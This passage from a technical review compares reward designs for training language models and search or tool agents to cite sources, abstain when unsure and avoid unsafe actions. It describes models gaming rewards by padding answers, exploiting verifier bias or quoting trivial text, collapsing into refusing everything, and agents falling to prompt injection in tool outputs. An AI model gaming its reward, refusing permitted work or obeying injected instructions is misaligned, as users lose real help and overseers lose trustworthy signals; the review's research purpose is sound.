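In the first of two training stages, the models practised answering and citing on 300 questions that the documents could answer. In the second, they trained on 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, with an extra reward for refusing those. The two stages together beat the second stage alone in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, by 6.8% on average on a combined score for correctness, refusals and citations. Sim and colleagues argue that learning to answer, cite and refuse all at once gives a noisy signal.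 The two-stage models also had slightly more training data, with 300 extra questions.

When Sim and colleagues removed the citation penalty, the models began answering nearly every question, whether or not the documents contained an answer. On QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with lists of answers, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for refusing at the right times fell from 67.96 to 22.78. This score averages two F1 values, one for answering answerable questions and one for refusing the others. Only 295 of the 1,000 test questions have an answer in the documents, so a model that always answers gets 45.6 on the first and zero on the second, an average of 22.8. The 8-billion-parameter model's score matches this average because it had stopped refusing altogether.

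The citation penalty probably affects refusals because it lowers the average reward for answering, while the reward for a correct refusal stays the same. Refusing then becomes relatively more rewarding when a model is unsure whether the documents contain the answer. The 4-billion-parameter model changed much less, probably because its instruction-tuned version already answered 99.8% of the QAMPARI questions with the penalty in place, which left little room for it to refuse less.

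The stricter reward also seems to encourage models to leave things out. Sim and colleagues suggest that a model may give only one or two answers it is confident about when the documents contain more. On QAMPARI, training with this reward lowered the answer correctness of an 8-billion-parameter model, first trained on GPT-4's answers, from 56.6 to 44.0 and its citation score from 50.9 to 40.8. They also attribute part of the loss in correctness to exact string matching. On ELI5, whose questions need long explanations, the same model's citation score rose from 38.7 to 53.4 with almost no change in correctness. The paper reports no human check of the entailment model's verdicts and no test of whether the trained models had learned to exploit its errors.

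### Making the checker quote its source

All the support checks above depend on a model that can detect whether a source supports a claim. *RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector for a closely related task, marking the parts of a generated text that a source contradicts or doesn't support. The method rewards the detector for grounding its own reasoning.

They first looked at the reasoning of an existing detector. When it had missed the unsupported passages completely, its reasoning was about 20 percentage points more likely to contain no quotation from the source. They then told the model to quote the relevant text at every step and subtracted a penalty from its detection score, which runs from 0 to 1:

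- If any step lacks a quotation, the penalty is 0.5.
- Otherwise, the penalty is the average share of each quotation that the source doesn't contain word for word, measured by the longest matching stretch of text.

A 50-character quotation whose longest match is 40 characters therefore receives a penalty of 0.2. On RAGTruth, a benchmark with human annotations, the 14-billion-parameter detector reached an average F1 of 60.1, compared with 56.6 for an earlier detector trained with GRPO on the detection score alone and 58.3 for an improved version of that detector. Both the instruction to quote and the penalty differ in this comparison. Adding only the instruction, without any training, raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 51.2 to 52.1.

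The penalty checks only whether a quotation appears in the source, so a detector could avoid it by quoting a single common word at each step, or a real sentence about something else. The formula can also penalise a loose paraphrase more than no quotation at all. If the longest match with the source covers only 30% of the detector's quotation, the penalty is 0.7, which is higher than the penalty for not quoting. The detection score limits these problems because useless quotations don't help the detector find the right passages. The judge model that Huang and colleagues used to analyse quoting behaviour agreed with human annotators 96% of the time, but it isn't part of the reward.

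### Recovering known citations with an outcome reward

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer-science papers, hid the citation in each, and trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to find the cited paper. The agent can search a scholarly index, inspect results and then select a paper, with five actions in total. The reward is 1 for the right paper and 0 for any other, and it uses no judge model or extra terms.

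The agent can select only a paper that its searches returned, so it can't fabricate a source. GopherCite's constrained quotations gave a similar guarantee. The reward therefore needs no fabrication penalty and only has to teach the agent to search and choose well.

After training on just 350 passages, the agent's accuracy on 299 passages from later papers rose from 49.4% to 59.8% across three test runs. Given the size of the test set, Choi and colleagues estimate the gain at between 6.4 and 14.5 points. A simple rule that searches for the passage's first eight content words and takes the top result scores 35.5%. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger open model, reached 72.0% without this training, so training a small agent doesn't fully replace using a more capable model.

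The agent selects one paper for one given passage and the program compares identifiers, so citation stuffing, copying and leaving out hard claims can't raise this reward. When identifiers differ between versions of a paper, the program compares titles, and Choi and colleagues reviewed 100 pairs of titles to validate that step. But only the author's choice counts as correct, so a paper that supports the passage equally well earns zero, and the program never checks whether the cited paper supports the passage.

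Combining the two approaches seems practical for reports. The program around the agent could reject any identifier that the tools didn't return. This would rule out fabricated identifiers, so the reward would only need to measure support and coverage. The 40% of DR Tulu's citation reward that now goes to valid identifiers could then go to those two checks, which are much harder to pass.

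## Training experiments that penalise unsupported answers and give credit for abstaining

When an agent's searches turn up nothing useful, abstaining may be the best response, but a reward for correctness alone never favours it. Several research groups have changed the reward so that abstaining can score higher than guessing. Most compare the answer with a reference and penalise false answers. An agent that correctly answers "McComb" from memory then earns the full reward, although nothing it retrieved supports the answer. Others penalise unsupported answers, whether or not they are true.

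### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns a, and a wrong answer earns −c. An agent that is right with probability p earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering. This is more than a when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

With a = 0 and c = 1, the threshold is 50%. Raising the penalty to c = 3 moves it to 75%. With a = 0.3 and no penalty for wrong answers, it is 30%. An agent that is 60% sure of the singer's birthplace should therefore answer when the threshold is 50% or 30% and abstain when it is 75%. If the reward depends only on correctness, a and c are both zero, so the threshold is also zero.

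Adding c to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + c makes no difference to GRPO. The rewards become 1 for a correct answer, (a + c) / (1 + c) for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A bonus for abstaining and a penalty for errors therefore both adjust a single setting, the threshold. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 train a model exactly as rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 would.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to benchmarks. They argue that language models keep guessing partly because developers optimise them for tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for this answer, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because these tests still reward guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

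Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want the target stated so that a model can adapt to it. If the test hides the penalty, the size of that penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better.

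During training, GRPO doesn't require the model to estimate p. If the model gets a question right in 30% of its attempts, then with c = 1 answering earns −0.4 on average and abstaining earns 0, so GRPO tends to favour abstaining on that question. But to abstain sensibly on new questions, the model has to learn to recognise some sign that it doesn't know the answer.

### Two values or three

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for training with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The two-valued reward treats abstaining as an error. The three-valued reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper's truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the average three-valued reward expressed as a percentage.

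The table shows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG with retrieved documents. The last two rows change the reward for abstaining.

| Training | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 | 5.3 |
| Two-valued | 0% | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 | 20.8 |
| Three-valued, abstaining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 37.2 |
| … abstaining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 | 30.8 |
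| … abstaining earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 34.7 |

Switching from a two-valued to a three-valued reward lowered the average share of correct answers across CRAG and three other datasets from 52.2% to 44.4%, and the average share of wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8%. The model avoided 3.7 wrong answers for each correct answer it lost. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the two-valued reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

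Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance. That result depends on their score, which also counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with an abstention reward of 0.5 would score 51.6, and the model trained with a reward of zero would score 49.2. The best abstention reward depends on how harmful a false answer is to the user, which can't be determined from the training data.

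All these figures concern false answers. A correct answer counts as correct even if the model ignored the documents.

### When a model abstains on everything

The same three-valued reward can fail completely. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models to answer questions from memory. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a set that people typed into a search engine. Abstentions rose quickly in the first steps, and accuracy fell. With the smallest batch size, 64, the Llama model soon abstained on every question, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning.

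Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. Suppose six of eight rollouts are wrong and two abstain. The abstentions have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. If one of the wrong answers were correct instead, the abstentions would still have an advantage of +0.71. Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, reducing the abstention reward to just above the reward for a wrong answer would not weaken the push towards abstaining in the first group.

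KARL's reward depends on whether the group contains a correct answer. If it does, the model can evidently answer the question, so a correct answer gets 1 and both abstentions and wrong answers get −1. If it doesn't, an abstention gets 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. This lowers the advantage of an abstention from +0.71 to −0.38 in the example with one correct answer, and leaves the advantages unchanged in the group without one.

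The remedy therefore also has two stages. In the first, half the training questions use a plain reward for correctness, under which groups of wrong answers and abstentions produce no update. The other half use KARL's reward, so the model doesn't forget how to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. These are the results for Llama on NaturalQuestions:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
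|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Correctness alone | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL's reward from the start | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

Using KARL's reward from the start gives almost the same result as the fixed reward, so most of the improvement seems to come from the mixed first stage. When Gao and colleagues instead rewarded only correctness throughout the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

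The full method recovers correct answers but also gives more wrong ones than the fixed reward. On correct minus wrong answers, KARL scores 26.0 against the fixed reward's 23.4 with Llama, but 2.1 against 6.8 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. KARL does clearly better on the score Gao and colleagues use, which falls sharply when a model abstains on most questions. Their rule also encourages a model to answer even when it is unlikely to be right. A model that is right in only 10% of its attempts will produce at least one correct answer in 57% of groups of eight, and in those groups abstaining earns the same reward as a wrong answer.

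### How the threshold interacts with the model's accuracy

A sweep in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the right setting depends on the model. The models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), with "I don't know" as an extra option. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

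| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

Before training, and without the extra option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. A model that couldn't tell its easy questions from its hard ones would do best to answer everything while the threshold was below its overall accuracy and abstain on everything once the threshold was above it. Granite behaves roughly like this, with its abstention rate jumping from 7% to 78% between thresholds of 37.5% and 50%. Qwen changes more gradually, which suggests that it is better at telling which questions it can answer. The test set had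 only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump is too large to be noise.

Jha and colleagues recommend abstention rewards between −0.25 and 0.3. The upper end of that range worked for Qwen but made Granite useless, so a designer can't assume that a value that works for one model will work for another.

The opposite problem arose on MATH, a set of competition-style problems with open answers. Granite wrote "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained. When supervised fine-tuning on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know" came before reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the problems. But it answered only 35% correctly and 26% wrongly, compared with 66% and 34% for the model trained without the fine-tuning. Correct answers fell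 by 31 points and wrong ones by only 8, a net loss under the reward used in training.

### Adapting the reward for search agents

A search agent has an extra reason to abstain too often, because a good answer may take several searches and a refusal takes none. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this "lazy refusal" in *To Answer or to Abstain* and try to prevent it with Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL). A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the reward for abstaining varies by question.

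They first measure how often a version of the agent that never abstains gets each training question right. Call this share p, and raise it to 0.05 if it is lower. The base reward for abstaining is then

base = 1 − p^γ

where γ, between 0 and 1, is what they call the courage factor. With γ = 1, a question the agent gets right 40% of the time has a base reward of 0.6, so the agent should abstain. With γ = 0.2, the base reward drops to 0.17 and the agent should try to answer. Solving p = 1 − p^γ gives the break-even point, which is 50% for γ = 1 and about 25% for γ = 0.2.

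During training, a second mechanism compares the share of rollouts in the batch that abstain with the share the formula predicts, and lowers the abstention reward if the agent abstains too much. If the formula predicts 20% and the agent abstains in 60%, the abstention reward for the question with a base reward of 0.17 falls to −0.42, below the reward for a wrong answer. The agent then temporarily gets a higher reward for making up an answer than for admitting that it found nothing. The correction has to act early, because it has no effect on a question once every rollout for that question abstains.

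Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to search Wikipedia. They started some runs from the ordinary model and others from a version given supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 search rollouts from a stronger model. The table shows averages over HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, with γ = 0.2 for the adaptive reward.

| Starting point | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
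|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 49.0 |
| | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| | Adaptive | 45.9 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| | Adaptive | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

An abstention reward of 0.05 made the agent abstain on almost everything, although by the threshold formula it should still answer whenever it is more than 5% sure. KARL's abstention trap probably explains this, because in a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward of 0.05 pushes the agent towards abstaining as strongly as a reward of 1. The fine-tuned agent finds more right answers early on, so fewer of its groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and fixed rewards don't make it collapse.

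The fairest comparison is between the last two rows. Both agents give about the same share of wrong answers, but the share of right answers is 4.1 points higher with the adaptive reward. The comparison changes both parts of the method at once, so the difference is hard to attribute to either. The value γ = 0.2 was also the best of six values on these same benchmarks, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new questions.

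Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy with precision (the share of attempted answers that are correct) in a single score, which rises from 55.6 to 58.5 for the fine-tuned agent. They also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data instead of changing the reward. When these made up 30% of the data, the ordinary model abstained too often, on 52.2% of the test questions, and the fine-tuned one too rarely, on only 1.8%.

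Because the method rewards abstaining most where the agent was weakest before training, users who ask about topics that the training data covers poorly, such as minority cultures, will tend to get more refusals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

A judge model also rated the agent's citations during training, but the results above again measure only whether answers match the reference. An agent could therefore score better by abstaining less often when it remembers the answer, without relying any more on its searches.

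### Testing the evidence before the answer

To penalise unsupported answers, the trainer needs to know whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) control this when they build the training data. They run several search systems on questions whose supporting passages annotators have marked. They include those passages in half of the examples and replace them with distracting ones in the other half. Many of the distractors look relevant because they come from real searches.

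The model can respond in two ways. It can quote the supporting sentences and answer, or it can declare the evidence insufficient and optionally give its best guess from memory with a warning. The reward then passes through three gates:

1. A valid format earns 0.5. An invalid one earns zero and ends the scoring.
2. The right choice between the two responses earns another 1. The wrong choice ends the scoring.
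3. If the evidence was sufficient and the model said so, it also earns points for how closely its quotation and its answer match the references, measured by word overlap.

Suppose the passages about the perfume don't mention where Britney Spears was born. A model that answers McComb as if the passages supported it earns 0.5. A model that warns that the evidence is insufficient earns 1.5, whatever it guesses afterwards. The reward in TruthRL would instead give the first model full credit.

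The gates imply a threshold of their own, but it applies to the evidence rather than the answer. Let s be the model's estimate of the chance that the passages are sufficient, and v the points it expects at the third gate if they are. Claiming sufficient evidence earns 0.5 + s(1 + v) on average, and declaring it insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − s). The claim therefore pays when

s > 1 / (2 + v)

With v = 1, for example, the threshold is one third. The points for a good answer therefore make the model more likely to claim support in doubtful cases. A designer who wants a more cautious model could give more points for a correct warning.

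Zhao and colleagues tested on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly when the search had found the evidence, and how often it gave the warning when it hadn't. A correct guess without the warning counts as a failure.

| Training | QASPER, answered correctly | QASPER, warned | HotpotQA, answered correctly | HotpotQA, warned |
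|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Supervised | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |

ARENA's training rewards the right passages and the right answer but gives no credit for flagging missing passages. Its model warns of missing passages less often than the untrained one on both datasets, so rewarding good evidence can make a model worse at reporting that it has none. GRACE avoids this decline, although its gain over the untrained model on HotpotQA is modest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRACE did slightly worse overall on HotpotQA than supervised training on the same data (70.8% against 72.4%), and it gave the warning in only 44.6% of the cases that needed it. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of their limited computing budget.

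The method needs labelled evidence for every training question. It also scores the quotation and the answer separately, so a model can copy the right sentence and still answer from memory. It therefore enforces a distinction between having evidence and lacking it, but doesn't ensure that the model uses the evidence to answer.

### Penalising claims in long answers

A long answer can be partly right, so the designer has to decide how to penalise its errors. If the penalty depends on the number of bad claims, each added claim risks a larger penalty, and the safest answer is a short one or none at all. If it depends on the proportion of bad claims, the model can reduce the penalty by adding safe filler, as it could under DR Tulu's citation reward.

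Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a third option, a yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. The models they trained answer from memory, without access to documents. To score a response, the training program retrieves passages from web pages saved in advance for each prompt, and a verifier model checks whether the response contradicts them. The response earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any.

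Padding can't raise this reward, because a single false claim still forfeits all of it. But like a count of false claims, the reward favours shorter texts. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a text with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with thirty passes 21% of the time. For short questions, abstaining earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so a model would have to be certain of its answer to do as well by giving it. The reward itself therefore gives the model no incentive to answer or to include more claims.

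A strong enough penalty on drifting from the reference model keeps the model from giving very short, uninformative replies. In one experiment, the model learned to give such replies with a penalty of 0.001, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The 8-billion-parameter model in the main experiment stayed useful with the lower value, so the right strength probably varies between models.

The main comparison was with VeriScore, which extracts the claims from a response and gives a graded reward equal to the share that the documents support. Another run used a judge model's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality as the reward. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of another model.

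| Reward | Bad claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, 0–10 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Yes or no | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Both factual rewards greatly reduced incorrect claims, but VeriScore also made the answers much lower in quality. The model trained on it drifted towards vague, obviously true statements and correct but irrelevant ones, as expected from the dilution argument. With the yes-or-no reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped wrong claims. On short questions about obscure facts, it abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to answer regardless, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't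 lost the knowledge.

Comparing the two factual rewards is complicated because VeriScore penalises claims that the documents don't support, including true ones, while the yes-or-no reward penalises only claims that the documents contradict. To partly isolate the effect of scoring by proportion, Chen and colleagues trained the model on the share of claims that the documents *don't contradict*. The model again padded its answers with less relevant facts, which suggests that scoring by proportion causes the padding. A 0–10 rating of factual accuracy from the same verifier also did worse than the yes-or-no verdict, because the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias towards certain styles.

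A graded score still has one advantage under GRPO. When every response to a difficult prompt contains an error, the graded score can favour the response with the smallest share of errors, while the yes-or-no reward gives them all the same score.

For a grounded agent, the contradiction check has a major weakness because it accepts invented details that no retrieved document mentions. These details contradict nothing, but they are exactly the kind of unsupported claim the agent should avoid. A stricter version would give a reward only when the documents support every claim. The closest test by Chen and colleagues gave one when at least half the claims had support, which still allows padding, and it lowered response quality.

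## Training experiments that penalise unsafe operations

Agents can make tool calls that are often impossible to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a password to a stranger, so several research groups have trained them with rewards for safe behaviour. These groups define "unsafe" differently. For a search agent, it may mean an answer that helps someone commit a crime, or the search query that led to it. For an agent with access to files or payments, it may mean a single call that nobody approved. Simple rules can catch some of these cases, while others need a classifier or a judge model.

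### Harmful answers and harmful searches

Giving a model a search engine can make it less safe. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on harmful requests with and without search. On StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, the safest model gave harmful answers to 1.9% of requests without search and 11.2% with it. A model that would normally refuse to explain how to track someone without their consent may, with search, look up court cases and summarise the methods described in them. Search-R1-style training for correct answers raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 27.3% to 36.3%.

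SafeSearch mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests and rewards the two differently. An ordinary question earns 1 for an exact match, and a format error costs 0.1. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × query score)

A judge model scores an unsafe answer −1.5 and a safe one between 1 and 4, depending on its helpfulness. A flat refusal scores 1. The judge also scores each search query +1 if safe and −3.5 if unsafe, and each later query counts 10% less than the one before.

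Suppose a user asks how to track someone secretly. One rollout searches for the relevant law, explains it and suggests legal alternatives. With a helpfulness score of 3, it earns 0.5 × (3 + 0.01) = 1.51. A flat refusal earns 0.5. A rollout that searches for hidden tracking apps and gives instructions earns 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.035) = −0.77.

The score of −1.5 for an unsafe answer is a lenient penalty. Suppose the agent can refuse for a score of 1 or try for a fully helpful answer worth 4, which the judge finds unsafe with probability u. Trying has the higher expected score when 4(1 − u) − 1.5u exceeds 1, which is true when u is below about 55%. For a modestly helpful answer worth 2, the limit is about 29%.

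The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter agents, all trained with PPO. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful answers on three benchmarks. RRB and StrongREJECT contain plain harmful requests, and WildTeaming contains harmful requests disguised with tricks such as role-play. The last two columns are for RRB.

| Training | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Helpfulness of safe answers | Rollouts with a search |
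|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 2.55 | 72.8% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.69 | 21.8% |
| … without the query term | 8.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.42 | 41.9% |
| … without the helpfulness score | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.81 | 31.9% |
| … without either | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.84 | 15.3% |

Exact-match scores for question answering stayed at 54.9% on TriviaQA and rose from 38.3% to 39.8% on HotpotQA. A 3-billion-parameter agent improved less on safety and still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the WildTeaming requests.

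The same judge model scored the answers in training and testing, which inflates the results. Zhan and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers, because it agreed with human labels more often than the original judge did (94.3% against 89.1%). SafeSearch reduced harmful answers by 79% to 85% under Claude's grading, compared with 93% or more under the original judge's. The two differed most on WildTeaming, where Claude labelled 15.7% of the trained agent's answers harmful and the original judge labelled 1.9%. The harmful requests used in training came from WildTeaming's own training set, so the agent may have learned to give some kinds of harmful answers that the judge misses on that dataset.

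The query term is small, but removing it raised harmful answers on all three benchmarks. A safe first query adds only 0.005 to the reward, while one extra point of helpfulness adds 0.5. Other positive weights also gave safer and more helpful agents than a weight of zero, so the effect probably doesn't depend on one particular setting. This may be partly because a query raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 78% chance (3.5 / 4.5) of being judged safe, so when a request is suspicious, the agent often does better not to search. When the reward left out the helpfulness score, adding the query term lowered harmful answers slightly on RRB but raised them from 0.2% to 1.6% on StrongREJECT and from 0.3% to 1.9% on WildTeaming. Every safe answer then earned the same 4 points, so an agent trained without the query term could earn them by refusing, and it rarely searched. Zhan and colleagues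 attribute the extra harm to the query term making the agent search more often.

### Execute, refuse or ask first

Refusal is a poor response to a request that is probably legitimate but risky, such as deleting an old folder. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the agent can also ask the user for approval. Each training request carries one of three labels, which determines what earns the reward:

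| Label | What the agent must do to earn 1 |
|---|---|
| Benign | Make a valid tool call without asking for approval |
| Malicious | Make no tool call and clearly refuse |
| Sensitive | Ask for approval, then act after a "yes" or hold back after a "no" |

Anything else earns 0, as does a rollout with broken formatting. If a tool returns malicious instructions, the agent must warn the user and wait for approval. Simple rules check for tool calls and approval requests, and a trained classifier recognises refusals. The labels come from the way the researchers generated the data, so no judge has to decide during training whether a request is dangerous.

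Because every correct response earns 1 and every mistake earns 0, an unapproved deletion scores the same as an unnecessary question. An agent that considers a request 45% likely to be benign, 40% sensitive and 15% malicious maximises its expected reward by executing it, despite a 55% chance that it should have asked or refused. A designer who thinks the deletion is worse would have to give it a lower score.

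On the researchers' own tests, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent handled 99.9% of malicious and 97.3% of sensitive requests correctly, up from almost none. On a public benchmark of risky requests, its score rose only from 15.3 to 50.1. Training on one type of threat could also weaken an agent's resistance to another. After training on user requests alone, the 14-billion-parameter agent became more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text returned by a tool contains hidden instructions. The score for successful attacks against it on the InjecAgent benchmark rose from 12.4 to 51.4. Adding malicious tool outputs to the training reduced this to 3.0, but the agent's score on the public benchmark of risky requests fell from 88.8 to 43.5.

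Sha and colleagues conclude that their agents stayed useful, but their measurements only partly support this. Both agents improved on the researchers' own utility test, but on BFCL-Live, a public test of tool calling, the smaller agent's score fell from 75.2 to 54.7 and the larger agent's from 74.8 to 42.2.

### Comparing rollouts or checking them item by item

A rule that only checks whether a call occurred says little about when things went wrong. An agent that refuses an injected instruction at once and an agent that opens a bank page before stopping may both end in a refusal. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, use a judge model that reads two complete rollouts of the same task and picks the safer and more appropriate one. The agent first plans, can then write an explicit safety check, and finally either acts or calls a "refusal tool", which ends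 the rollout. The reward is

R = comparison score + format score − length penalty

The trainer draws four rollouts per task and compares each with the other three. A win earns 1 point and a tie 0.5, so the comparison score runs from 0 to 3. Correct formatting earns up to 2 more points. If a turn is longer than 400 tokens, it loses (L − 400) / 400 points, where L is its length in tokens. An 800-token turn therefore loses 1 point, the value of one win.

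Suppose a web page tells the agent to reset a user's password. One rollout ignores the instruction, a second opens the account page and stops, a third stops after requesting a reset code, and a fourth completes the reset. A judge that ranks earlier stops higher gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0. Scoring each rollout separately might give the first three the same score, because none of them changed the password.

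The four comparison scores always add up to 6, however safe or unsafe the group is. If all four rollouts reset the password, the least careless one still wins its comparisons. The agent therefore learns something from a group in which every rollout failed, but training also reinforces an unsafe act.

In an ablation with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pairwise version refused 87% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests to agents, while a version with separate scores refused 79%. On Agent Security Bench, which tests agents under attack, direct prompt injections (malicious instructions in the user's prompt) succeeded 42% of the time against the pairwise version and 51% against the other. Removing the explicit safety check lowered refusals of harmful tasks further, to 59%. But not every model needs such a check. After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was more resistant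 to injections even though it wrote one in only 0.1% of its turns.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed scoring instead of comparisons. A language model writes a checklist for each task, covering four dimensions:

- tool use, for instance whether the agent called a forbidden tool
- arguments, such as whether a payment stayed below a limit
- the final response
- helpfulness

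A program checks every item except refusals, which a classifier detects. Each dimension gets a score from −1 to 1, and the reward is their weighted average. The weights, in the order above, are 3, 0.5, 2.5 and 0 for harmful tasks; 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 2.5 for sensitive tasks; and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3 for benign tasks. An incomplete rollout gets −0.5.

The average still lets one dimension compensate for another. In a sensitive task, an agent that calls the right tool with a dangerous argument but passes every other check earns (2.5 − 2 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5 = 0.53. An agent that does nothing unsafe but leaves the task unfinished earns (2.5 + 2 + 1.5 − 2.5) / 8.5 = 0.41. The designer can mark some items as strict, so that failing one gives the whole dimension a penalty score. In this example, the penalty would have to be large enough to bring the unsafe agent's score below that of the agent that didn't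 finish.

Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS with a rule-based reward adapted from Sha and colleagues, which left out the option to ask, and with one based on a guard model's overall verdict. For Qwen3-8B, average risk combines the failure rates on four safety benchmarks. The other columns report correct tool calls and resistance to inventing tools or results.

| Reward | Average risk | Correct tool calls | Resistance to invention |
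|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7 | 83.7 | 33.6 |
| Rules | 24.2 | 80.8 | 53.5 |
| Guard model's verdict | 26.0 | 79.2 | 56.3 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 61.6 |

With the larger Qwen3-14B, RUBAS was only slightly safer than the rules (24.8 against 26.4). With a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, both simpler rewards produced agents that repeated text or stopped calling tools in all three training runs. RUBAS avoided this but reduced risk only from 37.1 to 28.2. All versions trained on the same 2,353 tasks, 85% of them harmful, so an agent that never called a tool would have been right most of the time.

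An ablation with the same weights tested each dimension. Without the score for the final response, the share of safe behaviour fell by 12.0 points. Without the score for arguments, that share rose by 6.2 points, to 90.3%, but correct tool calls fell by 3.8 points, so an agent can look safer simply because it has become worse at using its tools.

### Subtracting points or cancelling the reward

In SafeSearch and RUBAS, a violation lowers the score but other terms can make up some of the loss. In the reward of Sha and colleagues, one violation removes everything. Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL) combines the two approaches. The method comes from *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a model can use a tool to look up safety rules before it answers a doubtful request. The reward is

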